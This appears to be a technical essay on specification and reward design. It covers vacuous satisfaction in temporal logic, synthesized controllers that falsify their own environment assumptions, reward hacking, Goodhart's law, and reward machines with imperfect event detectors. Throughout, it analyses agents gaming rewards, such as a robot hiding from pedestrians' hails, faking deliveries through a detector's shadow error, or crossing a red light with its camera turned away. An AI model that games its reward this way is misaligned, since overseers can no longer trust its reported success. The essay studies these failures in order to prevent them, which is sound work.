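Hardware engineers encountered vacuous satisfaction in model checking, where a program checks whether an existing design satisfies a formula. The formula G(r → F g) requires every request to be eventually granted. A design in which no request can ever arise satisfies it vacuously, even if the grant circuit is broken. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa laboratory reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the environment. These findings come from one group's practical experience, not a controlled count.

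Their method asks whether each part of the formula matters. If an engineer can change a part in any way at all and the design still satisfies the result, that part had no effect and the pass is vacuous. Kupferman and Vardi later showed that engineers need only try the most demanding change. Take a proposition that appears only without a negation, or only with one. In the first case the engineer replaces it with "false", and in the second with "true", counting the trigger of an implication as negated. For G(r → F g) this gives two checks:

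- Replacing g with "false" gives G ¬r. The design passes this if no request ever arises.
- Replacing r with "true" gives GF g. The design passes this if grants keep coming regardless of the requests.

Passing G ¬r is more worrying than passing GF g. If a coin toss set every signal at every step, G ¬r would be false with probability 1 and GF g would be true with probability 1. So a design that passes G ¬r must contain, or depend on, something that suppresses requests.

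The controller that never grants fails this kind of test. Replacing the g in its guarantee with "false" turns the guarantee into G ¬r, which requires that no request ever arrive. The controller still satisfies the implication, because the implication's assumptions are false on every trace.

Testing for vacuity takes little more computation than the original check. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) reports that, for LTL, one standard version of the test is in the same complexity class as model checking. But the result can depend on how vacuity is defined. Under an older definition, merely adding new propositions to the model can change the verdict on the property "if p is true now, it stays true at the next step" from vacuous to non-vacuous.

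*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* adapts the idea of vacuity to formulas that don't yet have a design. A formula is inherently vacuous if someone can simplify it without changing its meaning, which is possible exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. For example, G(r → F g) ∧ GF g is inherently vacuous because the second clause implies the first. G(r → F g) alone is not, because some arbiters satisfy it by responding to requests. A designer therefore can't use this check to learn that synthesis might return an arbiter that satisfies the formula vacuously.

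### Stopping the controller from breaking the assumptions

Much practical synthesis uses a restricted class of formulas called GR(1), for which the algorithms are far faster than for full LTL. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) explains that GR(1) synthesis also uses a stricter form of the implication, in which the controller must not violate the guarantees before the environment has violated the assumptions. This works for safety properties, which fail at a definite step. In the example with requests and grants, the controller that never grants breaks its guarantee one step after the first request. The environment has not violated its assumptions by then, so the controller fails the stricter requirement.

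But Bloem and colleagues show that the loophole returns if the guarantee becomes G(r → F g), which requires only that each request is eventually granted. This is a liveness property, so it never definitely fails at any step, because a grant might still come. The controller again grants nothing, and it never breaks its guarantee before the environment breaks an assumption.

A simpler check would have caught both versions. Ehlers and Raman mention a folklore technique among designers of deleting an assumption to see whether the formula is still realizable. A controller that keeps g on permanently meets either guarantee in any environment, so neither assumption was needed, and deleting them closes the loophole. The problem is harder when the controller does need the assumption.

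*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners of a maze, which has two rows of three cells connected only through the middle column. A moving obstacle in the maze could make this impossible by stopping in the middle forever, so the designers assume that the obstacle is another robot that has to keep visiting the other two corners.

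The synthesis tool slugs returned a controller that waits for the obstacle to move to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. If the obstacle doesn't set off immediately, the robot parks in the middle passage instead. Either way, the obstacle can no longer visit both its corners. This makes the assumption that it will do so false, so the robot satisfies its formula without visiting its own corners. Majumdar and colleagues report that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers of this kind.

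One possible repair is to restrict the assumptions. Bloem and colleagues describe a guideline from D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2013) that the environment must be able to fulfil the assumptions whatever the controller does. Designers can test this by swapping the roles and using the algorithm to look for a winning environment. If one exists, no controller can force the assumptions to fail. But Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, and it would exclude the maze, where the assumption about the obstacle is reasonable even though the robot can always block the passage.

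Meeting the condition doesn't make an assumption a good one, either. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) impose the same condition on the assumptions their algorithm computes for unrealizable formulas. They discuss a hardware specification in which a grant must eventually follow every request, but no grant may come directly after a cancel signal. An environment that cancels at every step makes the specification impossible to satisfy. Assuming that nobody ever cancels would solve this, and the environment could easily fulfil that assumption, but they note that the resulting system would ignore the cancel signal.

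The other repair restricts the controller. D'Ippolito and colleagues call a controller assumption-preserving if it never prevents the environment from fulfilling the assumptions. They also define a weaker "best effort" standard, which allows such interference only where every other controller that achieves the guarantees would also have to interfere.

Majumdar and colleagues build a similar requirement into the synthesis algorithm. After every finite sequence of moves, the environment must still have some way to continue that fulfils its liveness assumptions. In the maze, their algorithm returns the controller the designers wanted, which has the robot let the obstacle pass and then make its own trip. If an environment fulfils its assumptions when nothing stops it, both the assumptions and the guarantees hold. The running time grows at the same rate as for ordinary GR(1) synthesis. But the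 requirement doesn't limit how long the robot may keep the obstacle waiting, and it wouldn't exclude a controller that keeps g on permanently.

This requirement can't be written as a temporal formula over single traces. In some runs, the obstacle circles forever without reaching one of its corners. The robot is to blame if it would have blocked every turn towards that corner, but not if the obstacle could have turned off towards it at any time. Both cases can produce the same trace, because they differ in what would have happened on other runs.

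### Making the controller respond to its inputs

In *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017), Bloem, Chockler and colleagues addressed controllers that ignore their inputs. For an arbiter that must eventually grant each client's requests and never grant both clients at once, their tool PARTY first produced a two-state machine that simply alternates the grants. They then required at least one run to show that each client's requests matter, such as a run on which the grants to a client stop after its requests stop. LTL can't express this requirement either, because the requirement is that a certain run exists, while an LTL specification applies to every run separately.

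To test the method, the researchers deleted some clauses from each of three published arbiter specifications and ran PARTY on what remained. In all three cases, the new controller also satisfied the deleted clauses after one to four rounds of synthesis. The researchers stress that this isn't guaranteed in general, and that they couldn't directly measure whether the controllers came closer to what a user wants. The test also covered only three small arbiters, so it is weak evidence about larger systems.

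Requiring one such run is also a weak requirement, because a controller can ignore requests on almost every other run and still pass. PARTY can then require more such runs, but for some formulas this leads to an endless series of ever larger and less vacuous controllers, so there is no best one.

### Was the formula simply wrong?

One could reply that these examples show only careless specification, since the designers wrote an implication and the agent satisfied it. The test with the observer's labels supports this reply. The labels in these examples are already exact, so replacing them with the observer's changes nothing and the bad runs still pass. The formula must therefore be wrong or incomplete.

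Kress-Gazit and Torfah call a specification complete if every implementation that satisfies it is correct with respect to the user's intent, and they note that completeness can't be defined formally because it depends on that intent. By this standard, the specification was incomplete in every case above. But a specification is incomplete whenever an unwanted controller satisfies it, so calling it incomplete doesn't help designers decide what to add.

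The reply is most convincing for the requests and grants, where deleting two needless assumptions is enough. It's less convincing for the maze. The designers could try to forbid the robot from parking in particular cells, but they would have to think of every way of blocking the obstacle. They want the obstacle to remain able to do its job, and no formula over single traces can express that in general, so they need a different kind of requirement.

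The maze also resembles the worn lift. The obstacle visits its corners when left alone, so the assumption was true before the robot arrived. But it has to hold with the machine installed, and here that depends on which machine is chosen.

Missing requirements are also harder to notice in synthesis than in ordinary verification. Ehlers and Raman point out that when an engineer has already built a system, each mismatch between the system and its specification gives someone a reason to ask which is wrong. A synthesized controller always satisfies its specification, so no mismatch prompts that question. The same goes for a learning agent trained to full reward.

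### Agents that influence their own triggers

Some of this doesn't apply directly to learning agents. Their episodes end, and on a finite trace GF r means only that r holds at the last step, so the examples would need rewording. A learning algorithm also doesn't examine every controller, so it may never find the one that blocks the corridor. But an agent that earns reward for satisfying "if A then B" still has an incentive to make A happen less often.

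Suppose A happens at most once per episode, in a share p of episodes, and the agent then does B with probability q. The formula is true in a share

1 − p(1 − q)

of episodes. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, that is 80%. The agent can reach 90% by improving its response to q = 0.8, or by halving p to 0.25 and responding no better than before. As A becomes rarer, the agent also has less reason to improve. At p = 0.01, going from q = 0.6 to a perfect response adds only 0.4 percentage points, and the agent gets to practise in just one episode out of a hundred.

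Suppose the delivery company adds the rule G(hail → F stopped), so that its robot stops whenever a pedestrian raises a hand. A robot that takes empty back streets satisfies the rule because nobody hails it. A robot that drives close behind a van also satisfies it according to its own labels, because the van hides the pedestrians from its camera. Every label is correct on the back streets, but the detector behind the van misses people who are waving. These misses are the harmful kind because "hail" is the trigger of an implication, and the observer's labels would reveal the violation.

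Whether the back streets are acceptable depends on why the company wanted the rule. A route with fewer people is a good solution if the aim was to prevent collisions, but a robot that avoids residents is useless if the aim was to let them hand over parcels for return. Adding F hail to the formula would make things worse, because the robot would then gain from provoking people into waving at it.

A reward machine reads one trace at a time, so it can't distinguish a trace with no hail because nobody wanted the robot from one with no hail because the robot stayed out of sight. The designers can compare how often "hail" occurs over many runs of the trained policy and of an older one that serves the same addresses. A sharp fall would show that the new policy affects the trigger. To find out whether the robot avoids the people or only avoids detecting their hails, they would need a record of the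 street that doesn't come from the robot's own detector.

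## Why optimization finds the states where detectors were not tested

Training moves an agent towards states that earn reward, whether or not the detectors label those states correctly. A detector's average accuracy on a test set can therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the runs a trained policy produces.

Suppose the delivery company tests its image model on 1,000 recorded runs. In 200 of them the robot delivers the parcel. In 150 it leaves the parcel at a neighbour's door, which is a look-alike failure, meaning one that scores about as well as a success. In the other 650 it gets stuck on a kerb or never sets out. A common summary of such a test is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, a study of robots trained against learned rewards, point out that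 this figure is a weighted average:

A = λ · A(look-alikes) + (1 − λ) · A(other failures)

Here λ is the share of look-alikes among the failures, which is 150/800, or about 0.19. If the model always scores successes above stuck robots but does no better than chance against look-alikes, A is 0.19 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1, or about 0.91. As the robot learns not to get stuck, look-alikes make up more of the remaining failures. When their share reaches 70%, A is 0.65, although the image model has not changed. The company could have noticed the weakness by reporting the two kinds of failure separately, but only if someone had thought of neighbours' doors as a possible source of failure.

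### Goodhart's law and its extremal form

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind this, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes. In the regressional form, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. In the extremal form, optimization pushes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal are correlated. In the causal form, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. In the adversarial form, someone deliberately games the measure.

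The shadow run is an extremal case. Close to the door and in daylight, the label "delivered" almost always coincides with a real parcel, but at twelve metres at dusk the label can appear without one. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

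The street run is closer to the causal form. A delivery causes both an empty tray and a parcel at the door, so the two occur together in test runs, but an agent that brings about each one separately has not made a delivery. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel for language models. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

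The harm from selection depends more on the largest errors than on the average error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the damage is slight. If very large discrepancies are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, higher scores go with worse results among the top scores.

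### When a proxy can be hacked

A proxy is the reward that designers use in place of the true reward they care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when this is risky. Write J₁(π) for the expected proxy reward of a policy π and J₂(π) for its expected true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

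J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot can't randomize which rooms it cleans. But if it can, a 10% chance of cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the kitchen for certain, though its true value is only a tenth as much.

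Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Suppose the set of policies includes some policy and every slight adjustment of its action probabilities. Then two rewards that each distinguish between policies are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless two linear functions increase in the same direction, one rises while the other falls along some direction. A small step that way leads to a policy that scores higher on one reward and lower on the other, which makes the rewards hackable.

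The theorem can also cover the delivery robot if the agent's state includes the automaton's state, as in the office grid. The proxy reward is then the verdict based on the detectors' outputs, and the true reward is the fully informed observer's verdict. Unless the two rewards rank every policy the same way, some policy has a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward.

Skalse and colleagues show that, for a finite set of policies, safe proxies exist that don't simply reproduce the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. It also extends the theory to world models, the simulators or learned predictors in which agents often train. In this case the reward is right but the predicted consequences of actions are wrong, as with a lift program trained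 in a simulator where the car always coasts 8 inches. Two world models almost always rank some pair of policies in a large set differently, and there is no general guarantee even for a finite set.

Hackability means only that a bad pair of policies exists. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it also counts policies that training is very unlikely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability also doesn't determine whether the policy that training produces will be beneficial or harmful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a much weaker requirement, which compares only a reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired proxy.

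*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on how designers choose proxies. Designers usually imagine some ordinary behaviour, such as human driving, and pick a reward that works there. The definition therefore requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that occur under a base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journeys under human driving. Cars optimized for average speed blocked the on-ramps, so the highway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

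It's less clear how often this happens. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimized proxies in many small artificial environments and found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. They generated the rewards at random, so the figure doesn't estimate the risk for a carefully designed proxy. An agent can also exploit a proxy without this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an exploit can be present from the beginning, or raise the proxy without changing task quality.

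### Which runs become more common

Many training methods limit how far a policy may move from its starting point. They subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. Let τ be a run, r(τ) its reward, π₀(τ) its probability under the starting policy and π(τ) its probability under the new one. The objective is to maximize

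Σ π(τ)·r(τ) − β · Σ π(τ)·log(π(τ)/π₀(τ))

where β sets the size of the penalty, so 1/β measures the strength of optimization. To find the maximum, let

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β) over all runs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(τ) = β·log(π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β·log Z. Substituting this for r(τ) in the objective leaves

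β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best distribution, and it multiplies the starting probability of each run by a factor that grows exponentially with the run's reward.

Now group the runs into classes, such as successes and look-alikes. For small 1/β, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the new share of a class is approximately

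old share × (1 + (mean reward of the class − average reward of all runs)/β)

Under weak optimization, a class grows when its mean reward exceeds the starting policy's average, even if it doesn't outscore the successes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived this condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for language models that agree with a user's false belief, and Luo and colleagues used it to predict the results of robot training.

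In an invented example, the starting policy succeeds in 20% of runs, with a reward of 0.8. Look-alike failures make up 15% of runs, with a reward of 0.7, and other failures make up 65%, with a reward of 0.2. The average reward is about 0.4.

| 1/β | Successes | Look-alikes | Other failures | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15% | 65% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 39% | 24% | 38% | 0.55 |
| 4.6 | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.70 |
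| 20 | 91% | 9% | under 0.1% | 0.79 |

This reward would pass a ranking test perfectly, since every success outscores every failure. The share of look-alikes still nearly doubles before it declines. At first they mainly replace the many low-scoring failures. As those disappear, the average reward rises, and once it passes 0.7, look-alikes score below average and their share begins to fall. It doesn't drop below its original 15% until 1/β is about 14.5. The success rate rises throughout, so a team that watched only that rate would see steady progress. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, there is no hacking here either, if only successes count towards the true reward.

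Strong optimization helps in this example because the highest-scoring runs are real successes. If we swap the rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, look-alikes reach 85% at 1/β = 20, and successes fall to 15%. A few extreme scores can have a similar effect. If instead one look-alike in a hundred scores 1.0 and the rest of the table stays the same, the look-alike share is still 24% at 1/β = 2, but at 1/β = 20 it is 34% instead of 9%. Shapira and colleagues also describe how rare answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change as optimization gets stronger.

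The pattern doesn't depend on the KL penalty. In best-of-N selection, the system produces N runs and keeps the one with the highest score. It keeps a look-alike when the N runs include at least one look-alike and no success. This happens with probability 0.8ᴺ − 0.65ᴺ, which is 24% for N = 3 and 9% for N = 10.

The derivation idealizes training. It assumes the policy can choose any distribution over runs, although a robot can't choose how pedestrians move. It also only reweights runs that the starting policy already produces with some probability, whereas real training can lead to new behaviour. Luo and colleagues therefore treat it as a first-order description when training changes the whole policy. A class of runs can also grow only by replacing other runs, so if a look-alike can replace only successes, its reward has to exceed the average for successes.

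### How the structure of a formula changes the odds

With a pass/fail reward, let a be the starting policy's probability of a real success that passes, and b its probability of a false pass. The optimum multiplies the probability of every passing run by the same factor, so the ratio of b to a never changes. As optimization gets stronger, the share of false passes rises towards

b / (a + b)

If all the successes and look-alikes in the invented example pass the formula, the share of look-alikes rises from 15% to 34% at 1/β = 2, and then approaches 43%. It never declines, because the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 is gone. To reduce it, designers have to change the detectors or the formula so that b falls relative to a.

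**Conjunction.** Adding a condition to a formula with "and" can remove runs from the set that passes, but never adds any. Suppose the company fits a tag reader at the customer's door and requires it to fire together with the image model. If this rejects nine in ten look-alikes and no real deliveries, b falls to 1.5% and the limit drops from 43% to 7%.

A conjunction of detectors can be satisfied falsely when only one of them is wrong. In the shadow run, the scale was empty and only the image model erred. Two detectors of the same fact therefore give more protection than two detectors of different facts, because the agent can satisfy one of the different facts honestly and the other falsely. An extra condition can also make things worse. If the tag reader fires on only 40% of real deliveries but on 90% of false ones, the limit rises to 63%. Luo and colleagues found that a simple veto, which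 cancelled the reward whenever the robot moved an object not named in its instructions, failed on one task because successful runs also moved such objects.

The protection also depends on how hard the task is. Suppose three detectors of the same fact each fire falsely in 1% of runs, independently, so that all three do so in one run in a million. If the starting policy succeeds in 20% of runs, false passes remain negligible. If it succeeds in only one run in ten million, false passes outnumber successes by ten to one, and optimization preserves that ratio. Strong enough optimization also makes rare false passes common. When real successes are this rare, half of all runs pass at 1/β ≈ 4.6 with one such detector, and at 1/β ≈ 13.8 with three. Using three detectors instead of one makes false passes ten thousand times rarer before optimization, but only triples the optimization strength needed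 to reach that point.

**Disjunction.** Adding "or" can only let more runs pass. If the robot may leave the parcel either at the door or in a locker, a false label from either detector is enough, and training favours whichever is easier to trigger. Implications are disjunctions too, so a single missed trigger can satisfy one, as with the robot behind the van. "Eventually" is a disjunction over time steps, so a single false label at any step can satisfy it.

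**Sequence.** Suppose the company places a pressure mat on the doorstep, and wants both the mat and the image model to confirm the parcel. Compare two formulas:

- F(seen ∧ mat) requires both to fire at the same step.
- F(seen ∧ F mat) requires the image model to fire, and the mat at that step or later.

At the garden gate, the shadow triggers "seen", but nothing presses the mat. On the doorstep, the robot's own wheels press the mat, but from that distance the image model correctly detects no parcel. The robot can't use these errors to satisfy the first formula, but it can satisfy the second by pausing at the gate and then rolling over the mat. A conjunction at one step requires all the necessary errors to occur in the same state, while a sequence lets the agent exploit each detector's error in a different state. But requiring both signals at once can reject good runs, such as one where the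 camera faces the path while the robot sets the parcel down.

The protection from using several detectors depends on their failing in different states. Two image models that each err on 1% of states will both err on 0.01% of states if their errors are independent, but on at least 0.5%, fifty times as many, if they share half of their errors. Two models trained on the same daylight photographs may both mistake the same shadow for a parcel.

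Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found something similar when they combined several reward models to train language models. This reduced reward hacking, especially when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs instead of differing only in their fine-tuning. Some hacking remained because all the reward models shared some errors. A camera and a pressure mat probably share fewer errors than two cameras, but a second parcel left by another courier would still trigger both.

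### Several detectors or one learned reward

Designers could instead train a single model to score whole runs. One argument against this is that the policy could exploit extreme errors in the scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a proxy equal to true value plus an error. If very large errors are common enough, the policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence and achieving no more true value. For example, exploiting an error of 1,000 in just 1% of runs raises the average reward by 10, and changing so few runs adds only a small KL penalty.

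A pass/fail reward rules this out because a false pass is worth at most 1, so exploiting false passes in 1% of runs adds at most 0.01 to the average reward. Kwa and colleagues note that any bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, so capping a learned reward would prevent it too. They also tested open-source reward models and found scores consistent with the harmless kind of distribution, so the danger may be uncommon at present. A bounded reward still doesn't prevent the slower growth of look-alikes.

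The better argument for a formula is that designers can choose its parts. They can use different physical sensors for the same fact, require them to agree at one step, and test each separately. A single learned score may depend on anything in the image, and it's harder to tell which error a policy is exploiting.

A learned reward has the advantage of being graded. If it scores real deliveries even slightly above look-alikes, strong optimization eventually favours the deliveries, whereas a formula that accepts both cannot distinguish them. A learned reward can also reflect unwritten criteria. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, and that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. Somebody comparing videos would probably reject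 the flipped block without having listed those conditions.

It makes sense to prefer a formula when a few facts determine whether the task succeeded and independent sensors can check them. A learned score has the stronger case when success depends on many details that people can recognize more easily than list. The two can also be combined, with the formula rejecting runs that clearly fail and the learned score ranking those that pass. The combination still relies on the score correctly judging the highest-scoring runs that only look like successes.

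### What it costs to limit optimization

A larger KL penalty keeps the policy near tested behaviour, but it also preserves that behaviour's faults. In the invented example, 1/β = 2 gives 39% successes and 24% look-alikes, which is worse on both counts than 1/β = 20. Luo and colleagues likewise conclude that gentler optimization only slows the growth of look-alikes.

The usual penalty also compares the two policies' choices of action, which can be misleading on long tasks. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, while typical glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. They propose penalizing the difference between the states and actions that the two policies visit, measured by the χ² divergence. This is the average of (w − 1)² over the base policy's steps, where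 w is how many times as often the new policy visits each state and action. For a detector that errs on a share ε of the base policy's steps, a standard inequality limits the new policy's error rate to

ε + √(ε(1 − ε)·χ²)

With ε = 1% and χ² = 1, the limit is about 11%, so even this modest change in behaviour can make errors about eleven times as common. At χ² = 25, the limit exceeds 50%.

In the diabetes simulation, the policy trained with the usual KL penalty did no better than the base policy. Penalizing χ² divergence from the base policy's distribution of visited states and actions achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In a pandemic simulation, the best penalty achieved only about 21%. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which designers would have trouble finding if they couldn't measure the true reward.

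**Early stopping.** Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why true reward rises and then falls during training. The possible visit frequencies form a many-sided solid, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. True reward rises at first if the two rewards point in roughly similar directions. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Given a limit on the angle between the rewards, they calculate where to stop before any true reward within that limit could fall. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the actual angle is larger than the assumed limit.

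In the invented example, stopping training early doesn't prevent look-alikes from becoming more common, because they increase from the first step, alongside successes.

**Pessimism.** Another approach scores each policy by the worst of several plausible rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) maximizes the lowest result across every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. A simpler method trains several reward models and uses their lowest score. This works like a graded conjunction and fails for the same reason when the models share an error. It can also reject good behaviour that only one model scores low, and running several models takes more computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes how some researchers reduce this computation by giving the models a common core with separate outputs, which probably also makes their errors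 more alike.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means either controlling optimization or limiting the set of possible policies. A temporal formula can approximate the second, as in the repair that counts deliveries only in daylight and close to the door. The robot then gains nothing from the shadow at the gate, however strong the optimization, provided that the distance and light sensors work there. However, it also gets no credit for a good delivery after dark.

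## Experiments with reward machines whose events are detected imperfectly

In the previous section's calculations, the agent's reward depended on its detectors' labels. Li and colleagues studied agents that receive true rewards but have only estimates of the labels. During training, a reward machine computes the agent's reward from the true labels, which the agent never sees. The agent has to estimate its progress through the task from its own sensors, and it bases its actions on that estimate. After training, it has to act without the true rewards too.

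These experiments therefore test what happens when an agent loses track of its progress, but they do not directly test whether an agent will exploit a reward that its own detectors produce. Many of the runs still look like seam failures, because the task is finished according to the estimated labels but not according to the true ones.

### Three ways of tracking progress

An agent with the true labels can compute the reward machine's state exactly by applying the machine's transition rule at every step. Li and colleagues compare three substitutes for this method.

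In the **naive** method, the detector gives a yes or no for each proposition, and the agent applies the transition rule as if every answer were correct. A detector that works with probabilities gives the more likely answer.

**Independent Belief Updating (IBU).** The agent keeps a probability b(u) for each machine state u, and the detector gives a probability p(σ) for each possible set of labels σ. At step t the new belief is

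b_t(u) = Σ b_{t−1}(u′) · p_t(σ)

where the sum covers every pair of an earlier state u′ and a label set σ that would take the machine from u′ to u. Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if what the detector gets wrong now is independent of what it got wrong before.

**Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM)** uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, to estimate the machine's state directly from the whole history. The network is trained on histories paired with the true machine states, so it can learn that ten looks at the same object may give no more information than one.

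Li and colleagues also ask whether each method could be exactly right if its detector were as good as possible. All three can when the agent can observe everything, but only TDM can when part of the world is hidden. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a house has a dog, and the machine moves permanently from u₀ to u₁ once "dog" holds. After one step with no evidence, the belief in u₁ should be 0.5, which Naive cannot express. If the agent then sees that there is no dog, the belief should drop to zero. But the machine has no transition out of u₁, so IBU can only keep the belief at 0.5 or raise it.

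### Four environments

In Gold Mining, the small grid from the earlier examples, a robot has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. Four cells hold gold and two hold worthless iron pyrite. Li and colleagues set by hand the detector's probabilities for what each cell contains.

Traffic Light is a grid that the agent sees through a forward-facing camera. The agent drives along a road to collect a package and then returns home, passing a traffic light that changes at random intervals. Collecting the package and getting home each earn a reward of 1. An agent that runs a red light receives a penalty only when it gets home.

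In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house. Each of three chores needs doing with probability 2/3, but the robot can't see which ones until it enters the kitchen. It gets a reward of -0.05 for opening the kitchen door and for each chore it does, and a reward of 1 for leaving the house with the kitchen clean.

Colour Matching uses a simulated robot car that has a laser scanner and receives colour readings of nearby objects. An instruction names one of 18 colours, and the car must touch the pillar of that colour, avoid two others and enter a portal.

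For the last three environments, Li and colleagues used classifiers trained on random behaviour as the detectors. The 2,000 episodes came to about 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. They then ran each method's training eight times. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" agent that receives the true labels and a memory-only agent that receives no information about the reward machine's state.

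TDM learned about as fast as the oracle and did about as well in all four environments. The memory-only agent made little progress in any of them. The results for Naive and IBU varied:

| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs at a nearby pyrite cell, then heads for the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells before heading for the depot | Digs in several different cells |
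| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Wanders outside the kitchen | Goes in and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Li and colleagues describe the behaviours with words such as "often" and "typically", but do not report how many runs included a red light or an empty-handed trip to the depot.

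### Why the failures differ between tasks

The Naive robot in Gold Mining is the one that a single false label sends to the depot with pyrite. The IBU robot goes wrong more gradually, by counting every dig as fresh evidence. After k digs in a cell that it rates at 0.3, its belief that it has gold is

1 − 0.7ᵏ

which reaches 83% after five digs and 97% after ten. Every movement in this environment costs 0.02 while digging costs nothing, so digging on the spot is the cheapest way to raise the belief. For TDM in this environment, Li and colleagues used the same update but applied it only to the first dig in each cell. One dig in a cell rated 0.6 and another in a cell rated 0.3 bring the belief to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72, and the robot has to walk to a third cell to raise it further.

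In Traffic Light, the Naive agent drives backwards into the junction, so its camera faces away from the light and the detector has to guess the colour. The light tends to be red less than half the time, so it is more likely that the agent has broken no rule, and Naive records this as a fact. The agent gets through sooner than if it had waited, and its tracked state shows no violation even if the light was red. Nobody has attacked the labelling function, and the detector gives the best yes-or-no answer that its input allows. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no training on the task, to label recorded runs, it was nearly as effective as the custom detector, but no detector can determine the light's colour from an image that doesn't show it.

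IBU handles the same situation well because it keeps its uncertainty about the light. If the light were red 40% of the time, reversing through the junction would move 40% of the belief into the state for "ran a red light". The agent can learn that this state leads to a penalty, so it waits for green. The independence assumption does little harm here because each crossing is a separate event with its own chance of a red light.

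Lowering the threshold could also have fixed Naive. The agent must avoid the event "ran a red light", so under the one-sided condition the detector for that event should never miss it, and a threshold of 50% allows many misses. With a threshold of 10%, the detector would count every reverse crossing as a violation.

The results are reversed in Kitchen. When the robot is in the foyer, each chore has a 1/3 chance of already being done. Naive rounds this down and records all three as not done. It is wrong about one chore on average, but missing a finished chore is harmless because the task requires "done" to be true. The robot enters the kitchen to do the work and can then see which chores remain.

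IBU treats every step in the foyer as a fresh 1/3 chance that a chore is done. After t steps its belief that a given chore was done at some point is

1 − (2/3)ᵗ

After ten steps, IBU's belief that the chores are done is 98% for each chore and 95% for all three together. The true probability that all three were done from the start is 1/27, or less than 4%, and it doesn't change while the robot stays outside. The formula also implies that the machine never moves back from "done" to "not done", so IBU could not lower its belief even if the robot looked in and saw dirty dishes.

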